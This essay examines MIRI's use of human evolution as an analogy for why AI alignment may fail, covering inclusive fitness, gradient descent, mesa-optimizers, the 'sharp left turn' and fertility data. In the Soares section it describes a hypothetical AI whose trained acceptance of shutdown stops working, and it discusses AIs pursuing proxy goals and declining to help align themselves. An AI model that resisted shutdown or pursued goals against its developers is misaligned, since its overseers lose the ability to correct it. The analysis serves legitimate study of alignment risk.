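# The evolution analogy in MIRI's case that AI alignment will fail

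## MIRI's verdict on AI training and the biology behind its example

Natural selection favours genes that spread copies of themselves, but the people it produced mostly care about other things, such as sex, sweet food, friendship and children they love. Many use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that selection favoured in their ancestors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses this example to argue that training an AI hard towards a target does not necessarily produce an AI that wants the target.

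MIRI also holds that if anyone builds AI far smarter than people with today's methods, it will very probably kill everybody. People close to the debate give different impressions of how much that pessimism depends on the evolution example. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay by a critic, describes the analogy as MIRI's "primary argument" that present methods are doomed. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked MIRI's president, Nate Soares, why today's helpful chatbots should not give people hope, Soares answered with the evolution example. But when Rob Bensinger (2023) listed ten grounds for worry in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he used evolution mainly to make a point about ability, that human brains can do astrophysics although our ancestors were never selected for it. A flaw in the analogy would therefore nearly defeat the case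 the critic describes but do much less damage to Bensinger's.

### The verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was nearly the opposite of its current one. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis.

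MIRI's most compact official statement is *The Problem*, an introduction that Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and others published the same year. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding, and its research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. In May, MIRI (2026) again judged catastrophe to be the most likely result of present methods.

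"Present methods" refers to prosaic alignment, the attempt to align advanced AI with techniques close to those that already train neural networks. MIRI mainly has in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. MIRI objects that raters cannot judge plans they are not clever enough to understand, and that the method rewards particular behaviours without giving the system a settled goal of the kind its developers wanted. MIRI compares this with training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain acts with certain consequences, but it does not come to share your wish to stay alive.

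The tiger is a weak comparison in one respect, because its appetites are already formed, whereas a neural network gets whatever goals it has from its training. So MIRI needs another reason to think that training will produce the wrong goals, and it uses the evolution analogy to provide one.

Yudkowsky (2022) sets a low bar for successful alignment in *AGI Ruin*. He does not ask for proofs of safety or for a machine that shares human values exactly. He would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The reply that AI does not need perfect goals therefore does not contradict him, but the reply that ordinary training can produce roughly decent goals, good enough that some people live, does.

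Yudkowsky also does not think the problem is impossible. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives an example from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, at each unit, before the field found and adopted a far simpler one that works much better. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Yudkowsky expects that alignment has similarly simple, robust solutions, but that researchers will not find them in time.

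He thinks science normally finds such things by failing repeatedly, but the first serious failure with a system capable of killing everyone would also be the last. He says most of the danger comes from this. That claim doesn't depend on human evolution, but it needs a second claim, that the first attempt is likely to fail, and the evolution example is one of MIRI's main supports for that. Bensinger summarized the outlook as "extremely dire, but not hopeless". In *The Problem*, MIRI similarly says it could easily see the work taking several generations of researchers, and it wants superintelligence delayed for as long as that requires.

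### What natural selection favours

By the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions, as given in the forum essay *The selfish machine*, natural selection occurs when individuals vary, offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect who survives and reproduces. Traits that help their bearers reproduce then become more common without anyone choosing them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will themselves come under natural selection as companies and armies adopt the most competitive ones. That argument is about populations of AIs, whereas MIRI uses natural selection as an analogy for the training of a single AI.

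MIRI and its critics usually use the term "inclusive genetic fitness" for how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. Counting only an individual's offspring is an incomplete measure of success under selection, because its relatives carry copies of the same genes. An animal that helps a sister raise more young may spread its genes further than one that breeds alone. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out in 1964 and called the fuller measure inclusive fitness.

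A child carries half of each parent's genes. Full siblings share half of theirs on average, so a sibling's child carries a quarter of one's own. Suppose a woman can either have one child or spend the same years helping her sister, who as a result raises three more children than she otherwise would have. The woman's own child would carry 0.5 of her genes, while the three extra nieces and nephews would carry a total of 0.75, so helping would pass on more of her genes. Two extra would pass on the same amount as her own child, and one would pass on less. Under Hamilton's rule, which generalises this comparison, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Here *r* is one half, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than *c*.

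The word "extra" matters in that example because children the sister would have had anyway add nothing to the aunt's score. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain Hamilton's definition by the principle that each offspring should count only once across the whole population. They discuss animals that delay breeding to help raise their relatives' young and later get help themselves. If a biologist credits such an animal with both the help it gave and the help it received, the same young are counted twice, and helping looks more beneficial than it is.

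"Half of one's genes" also needs explaining, since any two people share nearly all their DNA. Relatedness measures genetic similarity beyond that shared background. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* defines it so that an individual has a relatedness of 1 to itself and 0 to a randomly chosen member of the population. The theory therefore does not predict that people will be generous to everyone.

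Biologists still disagree about how to measure inclusive fitness. Fromhage and colleagues have proposed replacing Hamilton's measure with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring an individual gains or loses through the actions of others. Wild and West reply that the new measure does not by itself predict the direction of selection, and that its proponents' criticisms of Hamilton's measure come from misreading it. MIRI's example can hold whichever side is right, because the dispute is over which individual an extra child should be counted toward, and a couple who use contraception and put the saved effort into travel have produced no extra child.

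Wild and West call it an "incredibly useful approximation" that organisms look *as if* something had designed them to maximise fitness. This matters to MIRI's analogy because inclusive fitness is a biologist's summary of what tends to spread, not a target that anyone wrote down. With a neural network, by contrast, engineers do choose the formula. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but adds that this does not improve the outlook for AI.

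### Gradient descent, reward and inner goals

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by a long series of simple calculations, and billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, determine the result. The weights start out random and the outputs are useless. Training then runs a loop. Given the words "the capital of France is", a language model produces a probability for each possible next word. A formula called the loss converts the result into a single number for how wrong it was. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct word, so a model that puts 0.1 on "Paris" has a loss of about 2.3, and a model that puts 0.9 on it has a loss of about 0.1. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the other direction:

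new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The procedure is called gradient descent, and it repeats billions of times in a large model, according to AI Frontiers' summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book (2025). Natural selection has no counterpart to the slope and can only keep or lose whole organisms. Much of the criticism of MIRI is based on this difference.

Many tasks have no single correct answer to compare the system's output with, so developers use reinforcement learning. The system acts, a human rater or a program scores the result, and training strengthens or weakens the tendency to act that way. The score is called the reward, a slightly misleading name because it suggests something the system enjoys and works for. Reward is a quantity in the update rule, and a trained system may or may not end up wanting it, or even knowing about it.

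An outer objective is the measure by which a training or selection process scores what it produces. Loss and reward are examples. An inner goal is what the resulting mind itself pursues, if it pursues anything. The standard terms for the relation between the two come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which was written with MIRI's support. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible options for those that score well on some objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it was one. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. The network it finds might sometimes be one too, for example if it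 compares possible plans and picks the best. In that case, the paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is then the outer objective, and the mesa-objective is the inner goal.

Two things can now go wrong. The developers may write down a formula that does not capture what they want, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of outer alignment. Or the formula may capture what they want and the network may still pursue something else, a failure of inner alignment. MIRI thinks the inner problem is more fundamental, because developers are so far from being able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal that the danger of choosing a bad one hardly arises.

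A toy example in the paper shows how an inner failure could escape notice. An agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward whenever it reaches a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score identically. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first agent will go to a door, while the second will navigate competently to a red object. More training of the same kind would not help, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in the training mazes. Training on mazes with doors of other colours would, so a lot depends on whether developers can foresee which accidental regularities matter.

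But why should training produce a goal-seeking network at all, and not simply a big collection of habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Let *P* be the total search effort that training can spend, *N* the number of different situations the system must handle, *x* the search the finished network does for itself on each occasion, and *f(x)* the effort that training must spend to build a network capable of that. If every situation needs its own separate policy, the effort that bears on any one of them is

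(*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*

In an invented example, *P* is 1,000 and each unit of *x* uses up 10 units of it. With five situations, a network of pure habits gets 200 units of effort per situation, and one that does as much of its own searching as *P* allows gets 100. With a hundred situations, the habits get 10 and the searcher still gets 100. More varied situations therefore favour networks that search for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model rests on many questionable simplifications, and it does not establish that real networks search in this sense. In 2019 they thought that the systems of that time contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody could say whether later ones would.

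The paper illustrates these terms with evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and inclusive genetic fitness is, to a first approximation, the base objective. Plants are like the network of habits because they carry out responses that selection has already tuned. Human brains plan, which makes them mesa-optimizers, but their objective isn't genetic fitness. People tend not to care how common their own gene variants are, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to "live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as an existence proof, and leave the careful arguments for later in the paper. An existence proof shows only that a mismatch can happen, but MIRI's figure of more than 90% requires a mismatch to be likely. In 2022 Yudkowsky was already using the same example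 to argue that it is.

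## What MIRI asks the evolution example to show

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have drawn at least five different conclusions from the human example. These are easy to confuse because most are supported with the same examples, contraception and sweet food. MIRI does not use the names given to the conclusions below.

1. The mismatch claim: selecting hard for something need not produce a mind that wants it.
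2. The proxy claim: the mind will instead want odd things that happened to go along with the target, and these are hard to predict.
3. The divergence claim: those things and the target come apart when intelligence opens new options.
4. The jump claim: abilities spread suddenly to new domains, and alignment does not spread with them.
5. The loss claim: an AI that related to human good as humans relate to genetic fitness would leave almost nothing that humans value.

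A critic can accept the first claim and still reject the other four. Yudkowsky and Soares arrived at the claims in a different order, and Yudkowsky started from a point unrelated to AI.

### The 2007 essays

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. An organism that executes its adaptations does what they incline it to do, whether or not that still helps it reproduce.

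Yudkowsky's main example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce and people needed them, so those who liked them left more descendants. Our taste buds haven't changed since then, but our food has. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find, and Yudkowsky calls it a superstimulus.

Yudkowsky distinguishes where the taste bud came from, what it is and what it does now. It came from a long line of ancestors who liked apples, ate them and had children. It is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes people want more of the kind of food they just ate. Today it may lead someone to eat chocolate, gain weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children, the reverse of the effect that spread it. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver. The purpose of driving screws was in the designer's mind, not in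 the metal, so a screwdriver with the wrong tip will not reshape itself to fit the screw.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same year, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection did not build creatures that care only about fitness. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need a separate feeling of hunger, because it would eat once it had worked out that reproduction requires food. It would see no point in sex with birth control. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net burden on the family.

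Yudkowsky's explanation for why we are not like this is historical. Brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal cannot foresee that sugary food in the autumn will become the fat that gets it through the winter to mate in spring, so its genes built a brain that finds sugar rewarding. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. Adding planning to the existing rewards was a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around fitness, which natural selection could not have done all at once. Nobody even had the concept of inclusive fitness until the last century. He sums up the result as "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire", where a utility function is a ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them.

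He gives most of the blame to evolution, which he calls "stupid in an absolute sense". He says a human engineer who had just invented a brain that plans would have written the goal in directly and told the creature that fatty food and sex usually serve that goal, so the creature wouldn't have invented condoms. He is also glad about the outcome, because he would not want to fill the galaxies with efficient replicators. He draws no conclusion about AI in either essay. If anything, his example of the competent engineer suggests that people who build minds on purpose could avoid evolution's mistake.

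### Four items in *AGI Ruin*

By June 2022 Yudkowsky was using the same facts to warn AI developers. His *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI publishes on its website, is a numbered list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. He relies on human evolution mostly in items 15, 16, 21 and 22.

Item 16 is the clearest statement of the mismatch claim. Yudkowsky writes that training very hard on an exact loss function does not create, inside the AI, a representation of that function which the AI then keeps pursuing when conditions change. His evidence is that humans "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". He also stresses that a "very exact, very simple" loss function does not prevent the problem. So in the terms of Hubinger and colleagues the human case was a failure of inner alignment, not outer. The argument runs like this:

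1. Natural selection scored our ancestors by one simple measure, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The minds that came out of this process do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Gradient descent also scores behaviour from outside, and no step in it writes the measure into the network as a goal.
4. So training an AI hard on a measure need not produce an AI that pursues the measure.

An existence proof is enough to support that "need not". For the stronger conclusion that the same thing will probably happen to AI, Yudkowsky writes that it happened in "the only case we know about" and that he sees "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again". He gives those reasons in a single clause about the order in which a search with limited resources finds solutions. He holds that the first ones to score fairly well do not have the score as their goal. For instance, a search can find a creature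 that likes sugar much more easily than one that understands fitness and wants it, and the creature that likes sugar does well enough.

The stronger conclusion therefore needs a premise about what searches tend to find first, which Yudkowsky asserts in item 16 without argument. The proposals he dismisses at the end of the item are also rather naive, because they assume that heavy training on some simple concept gives *perfect* inner alignment with it. Yudkowsky says at the start of the essay that he would settle for far less than perfection, so item 16 leaves open how bad an imperfect result would be.

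Item 17 explains why the competent engineer of 2007 is no help. Yudkowsky says that under current methods nobody has a general way to give a system a chosen inner property, or to check that it has one. Developers can only score the behaviour they observe, so they are in much the same position as natural selection, whatever properties they would prefer to build in.

In item 15, Yudkowsky thinks that fast gains in ability are likely and may simultaneously break many of the things that alignment depended on. This matters because developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to be dangerous and then rely on the result when it is strong, so its good behaviour has to survive a large change in conditions. As evidence, he describes a human "takeoff" of about 50,000 years and says that people did not break with genetic fitness when farming began, some 40,000 years into it. In his account the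 break came later, when people gained, quickly by the standards of natural selection, contraception and a great deal of other technology that their ancestors never had. They also reflected on themselves more and took more of their aims from culture.

Yudkowsky then anticipates readers who will object that gradient descent is different, for example because it has "less of an information bottleneck" than a genome. In his view, they give great weight to other cases and little to "our one data point actually featuring the phenomenon in question", by which he means an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. He counts only one data point because none of the many neural networks trained by 2022 was a general intelligence. He recommends scepticism towards anybody who ignores "this one warning", especially if they offer no equally deadly alternative prediction. He puts more weight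 on the example here than anywhere else in the list, but he does so in a parenthesis, under a heading in which he claims only that fast gains "seem likely" and "may" break things.

Items 21 and 22 work the other way round, with Yudkowsky starting from a general consideration and using it to explain the human case. When you have a wrong belief, he writes in item 21, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Questions about the world have roughly one right answer, so a simple training process will push almost any mind towards it. Goals have no such answer, so training never corrects a system whose goal merely fits the training cases, such as the maze agent that sought red things instead of doors.

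He calls this "the very abstract story" about why our ancestors' abilities carried over to Moon landings but their pursuit of fitness did not. He expects the same of both natural selection and gradient descent. He states what he calls the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Here, "generalize" means to keep working in situations unlike those in training.

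In item 22 he adds that "a relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and therefore why general intelligence exists at all. He sees no comparable simple core of alignment, especially not one that gradient descent could find more easily than natural selection could have found "want inclusive reproductive fitness".

### The sharp left turn

Later in 2022 Soares named this idea the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI will start to work really well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and will be able to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He predicts that the AI's alignment will fail at the same moment. In his view, this doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

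He writes that "the central analogy here" is that optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness does not produce humans who mentally optimize for it. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot reason about how either affects their fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness once they were able to. Instead, they invented condoms, and they will fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food.

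He also describes a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in simulated worlds and video games. The systems pursue the objectives their operators describe, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and give good answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn, and its training to accept shutdown stops working, although its training not to fool itself about bad news still works.

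The post is the clearest source for both the divergence claim and the jump claim, although Soares does not separate them. The divergence claim goes:

1. In the ancestral environment the things people wanted went along with fitness, so wanting them worked about as well as wanting fitness would have.
2. Human intelligence later created ways to get the wanted things without the fitness.
3. People took them, and went on taking them after they understood what selection had favoured.
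4. A highly capable AI will have options that did not exist in its training.
5. So an AI whose goals merely went along with its training target can turn away from that target when it becomes capable enough, with no change in what it wants.

Soares used snacks to make the same point when Clearer Thinking asked him about today's helpful chatbots. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, and then we invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what helped them in their original environment became large after what he called a "technological upgrade".

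Nothing in the divergence argument requires the change to be quick. It would go through if an AI's options widened over decades. The jump claim adds speed, and it adds a reason why abilities should hold up in the new conditions when goals do not:

1. The same general skills of reasoning serve in many different fields, so a mind that acquires them becomes able in fields it never trained for.
2. This can happen abruptly, as it did when humans appeared among the other animals.
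3. The world corrects a mind's mistakes about facts in the new fields as it did in the old ones.
4. Nothing corrects a goal that fitted the training cases and departs from the intended goal outside them.
5. So when an AI's abilities spread suddenly to new fields, its alignment will not spread with them.

Soares uses the human case mostly for the first two premises. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and they far surpass other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He calls humans "the one real example of intelligence being developed" that we can look at. For the other premises, he argues that minds with many different starting points converge on good reasoning, but that they don't similarly converge on the goals we prefer.

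The human case does illustrate the contrast, though. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not at all eager to replace their love of good meals with calculations about fitness.

Readers had already objected to Soares that natural selection does not optimize intelligently, or that the invention of culture set humans apart. He reports these objections without answering them, and says he is "flatly summarizing" his point instead of arguing for it. He grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can see trouble coming and adjust the training.

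He also expects to learn little about the problem before the turn comes. He treats an AI's skill at moral questions as hardly any evidence about whether its alignment will survive the turn. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he argues, but enhanced chimpanzees would be no likelier than enhanced squirrels to abandon hunger in favor of fitness. He writes that most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence "that we've already seen", and calls this an inconvenient property of his view. His case therefore depends more heavily on the human example.

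### Three claims, one of them uncontroversial

In October 2022, after people had objected to his saying that humans do not maximize genetic fitness, Soares wrote that several claims were getting mixed up in the argument, and he separated three. The first is that humans "are not literally optimizing" for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. He hopes this is uncontroversial. The second, which he calls stronger and more controversial, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way our values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The third is that minds do not become nice by default, so AIs will not give humanity a large share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation. He endorses the third claim but does not argue for it there.

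The uncontroversial claim is only about people. It is just the second premise of the mismatch argument, so a reader can agree with Soares about it and still reject every conclusion about AI. Soares asks for "a bit more separation of claims" in future debates, and says his second claim is less obvious than the first, though it still seems clear to him.

That second claim is the loss claim, which Soares makes most clearly in this essay. He considers the reply that humans did not stray very far from fitness, since people love their children and many badly want to have some. By the same reasoning, it might not be so terrible if an AI cared about friendship, art and fun alongside some alien goals. Soares responds by asking you to imagine that your children were going to move their minds from biology to silicon. He expects that you would still love them without their genomes, and would not feel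 that almost everything of value had gone. Loving your children has so far gone along with passing on your genes, but he thinks the two would separate further as we move away from the conditions in which our ancestors lived.

His argument, in steps:

1. Human values include something close to genetic fitness, such as love for one's children, but not fitness itself.
2. The best outcome by any one set of values is usually an extreme one, and at the extremes even similar values call for very different things.
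3. So people with enough power to get just what they wanted would keep the love and could let the genes go.
4. An AI might have goals that resemble human good only as closely as human values resemble fitness.
5. If it had the power to get just what it wanted, it would leave a future with almost nothing in it that humans value.

Soares imagines such AIs using "goodness-condoms" to get what they want from the stars without any risk of real fun. He also presents the usual rejoinder that a real AI will have a mind of limited size and live among other intelligent creatures who treat it better if they can trust it, rather than being an unopposed optimizer in an empty universe. On this view, pressures like these gave humans fairness and honesty and might do the same for an AI. Soares calls this wishful thinking that mistakes where human niceness comes from, but he defers the argument.

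### Why ice cream?

Soares's 2023 *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* states the proxy claim most compactly. He writes that when you grow a mind, it does not come to care about what you ask or train it to care about. He expects it to care instead about correlates of the training signal (things that tend to occur together with it) "in weird and specific ways". In his example, natural selection could have favoured people who want whatever food they judge useful for spreading their genes. Instead it produced a large and complicated set of tastes, with details such as "ice cream is good when it's frozen but not when it's melted".

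1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate the foods that helped them reproduce.
2. Their descendants came to want certain tastes and textures that went along with those foods, and the wants carry details that have nothing to do with reproduction.
3. Somebody who knew only what selection favoured would not have guessed those details.
4. Many things go along with an AI's training signal too, and the signal alone does not settle which of them the AI will come to want.
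5. So an AI will probably want odd correlates of its training signal, and its makers will not be able to say in advance which.

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay also used ice cream, but to make a different point. The essay described it as a stronger dose of the sugar, fat and salt that our ancestors needed, and anyone who understood taste buds might have predicted something like it. Soares's 2023 argument relies on people wanting it frozen, a detail of human taste that could not be predicted from the need for calories. The proxy claim needs details like this because it is about what engineers can predict.

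The three obstacles of the title are that alignment research also makes AI more powerful, that officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones, and that untested theories seldom work on the first serious try. None of them comes from evolution. The ice cream example appears in a parenthesis in the background section. Soares returns to evolution once more, when he doubts that AIs would help with research on aligning them. He suggests they would no more do so than humans would take up eugenics to turn humanity away from fun and towards genetic fitness. Also in the background section, he expects the outcomes that an AI cares about to include nothing good by default. This goes further than saying that AIs will want odd correlates, because an odd goal could still leave room for people, and ruling that out takes something like the loss claim.

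### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, "You Don't Get What You Train For", brings several of the claims together for general readers. Two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, observe apes on the savannah and try to work out what the apes' descendants will want, but they do not come up with ice cream. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection for calorie-rich food gave people taste buds that favour sugar, fat and salt. Bear fat with honey and salt has more calories than ice cream, yet people often prefer the ice cream. Some deliberately eat sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories.

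The bear fat and sucralose examples support different claims. People's preference for ice cream over bear fat supports the proxy claim, since it is peculiar and doesn't follow the calories. Sucralose supports the divergence claim. Chemists found a way to provide sweetness without the energy that made sweetness worth liking, and people who know this buy sucralose for that reason. MIRI combines the two claims to argue that the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about would be complicated, that engineers could not predict it in advance, and that it may not be predictable even in principle.

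Readers of the book disagree about what sort of inference this is. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats it as an argument from one case to another. Selection optimized us for reproduction, yet we don't mind wearing condoms, so we have no reason to expect training language models to go any better. On this reading, the argument depends on how alike evolution and AI training are. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the core argument more broadly. Knowing that natural selection or training on data produced a mind, he writes, "tells you little about what it will want" outside the conditions of that selection or training. On his reading, evolution and AI training are two instances of one general principle.

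The book's online supplement has passages that fit each reading, and its tone is more cautious than that of *AGI Ruin*. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to explain where human kindness came from. They guess that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as models, and that as a side effect we wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Natural selection could take this shortcut because our ancestors were predicting brains of the same kind as their own. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something quite unlike itself. With this argument, Yudkowsky and Soares take up the claim about niceness that Soares had put aside in October 2022.

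MIRI adds that culture makes prediction harder still. To foresee what people value today, the two aliens would also have had to predict human society and its moral arguments. MIRI notes, for example, that Christian belief in the equality of souls played a part in the fight against slavery. It also observes that people differ a great deal in their values, which is a bad sign if we think of natural selection as an engineer who wanted a reliable result.

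In this supplement, the human case is one of "many different lines of evidence" that point to real difficulty in getting AIs to want the right things. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, they take seriously the information bottleneck, a difference that Yudkowsky had treated as a likely rationalization in 2022. They say that gradient descent can take in far more information than a genome can, and argue from this that AI training is even less likely than evolution to produce honesty and friendship. They also warn against ranking language models on a scale of animals, as if a chatbot were at the stage of a lizard or an insect. Specific, narrow analogies can sometimes help intuition, they write, but they "recommend using them with care".

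## Whether humans really diverged from genetic fitness

All five claims assume that natural selection favoured genetic fitness and that humans came to pursue other things. The evolutionary psychologists whose work Yudkowsky drew on agree, but the way they describe this also raises a problem for the analogy.

Yudkowsky took his phrase about adaptation-executers from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They argue that selection affects behaviour only indirectly, by building the mechanisms that people inherit over many generations. Those mechanisms respond to whatever situation a person is in, and nothing then adjusts the response to suit the person's genes. In their example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs. A biologist who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt helps Susan reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism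 gives people a taste for salt, and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when our species evolved. Their question can have a good answer even if salting eggs does nothing for Susan's fitness.

They think that some of these mechanisms do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but that none of them represents fitness as a goal. They add that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

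If they are right that no human mechanism aims at fitness, the mismatch claim is true of humans. If they are also right that no system could have such a goal, the human case is a worse guide to AI, because selection failed at something impossible. AI developers mostly want to instil goals like "help this person", which look more like "protect your infant" than "maximize your fitness". Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in 2007 that a creature that cared only about fitness was possible in principle. People who have studied biology can at least understand the goal and could adopt it, but they learn it during their lives. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a recent essay by a critic, argues that genes could not reliably produce adults who want something so abstract whatever environment they grow up in, so the absence of such adults is very weak evidence about AI training.

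### Fertility and descendants

It is easier to measure how many children people have than what they want. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The usual figure for the replacement level, at which each generation replaces the one before it, is 2.1 rather than 2, partly because some children die before they can have children of their own. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* (2024), more than half of all countries are below it. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* gives 1.5 to 1.6 births for the United States, Britain and France, 1 for China and 0.8 for South Korea. Somalia and Chad have the highest rate, 5.9.

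In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity is likely below replacement fertility as of 2026, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. They put the global replacement level nearer 2.20 births per woman, because more children die young in poor countries, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

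A simple calculation shows what such rates do to a person's genes. Suppose a woman carries one copy of some rare gene variant. Each of her children has a one in two chance of inheriting it. If she has one child, who has one child, who has one child, the expected number of copies goes

1/2, 1/4, 1/8

and after ten generations it is below one in a thousand. If everyone in her line has two children, she has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, and the expected number is

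2 × 1/2 = 1, 4 × 1/4 = 1, 8 × 1/8 = 1

so it never falls. With *n* children per person, the number after *k* generations is (*n*/2)^*k*. At 1.5 children it is down to about 0.42 after three generations. At 5.9, if every child lived to have children, it would be nearly 26.

These are numbers of copies, while natural selection changes the *share* of the population that carries each variant. If other couples average two children, the share carrying the variants of the woman with one child halves every generation. If every couple has only one, the copies of all variants halve together, so hers keep their share even as the population heads toward extinction. Much of the argument about whether humans have failed by the standard of fitness comes from this difference.

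Low fertility does not by itself show that people are neglecting their fitness. A couple with two healthy, well-educated children might end up with more great-grandchildren than a couple with six poor ones. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that smaller modern families may be adaptive in this way, according to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. They found evidence of such a trade-off, in which having more children reduced those children's survival and reproduction.

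Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea in a rich modern country. They took 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and traced all their registered descendants to the end of 2009. To calculate each cohort member's long-term fitness, they estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and added up the results.

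Cohort members whose parents had fewer children got better school marks, were likelier to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of this advantage reached the parents' great-grandchildren, but it did not produce more descendants. Goodman and colleagues found that long-term fitness rose in an almost straight line with the number of children, for people from richer and poorer families alike. It did not even level off at the largest family sizes, whereas it would have fallen if a moderate size were best. Somebody with four children could therefore expect about twice the long-term fitness of somebody with two. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, and those children averaged 1.8, so a variant that a cohort member carried had about 0.85 expected copies among the children and 0.77 among the grandchildren.

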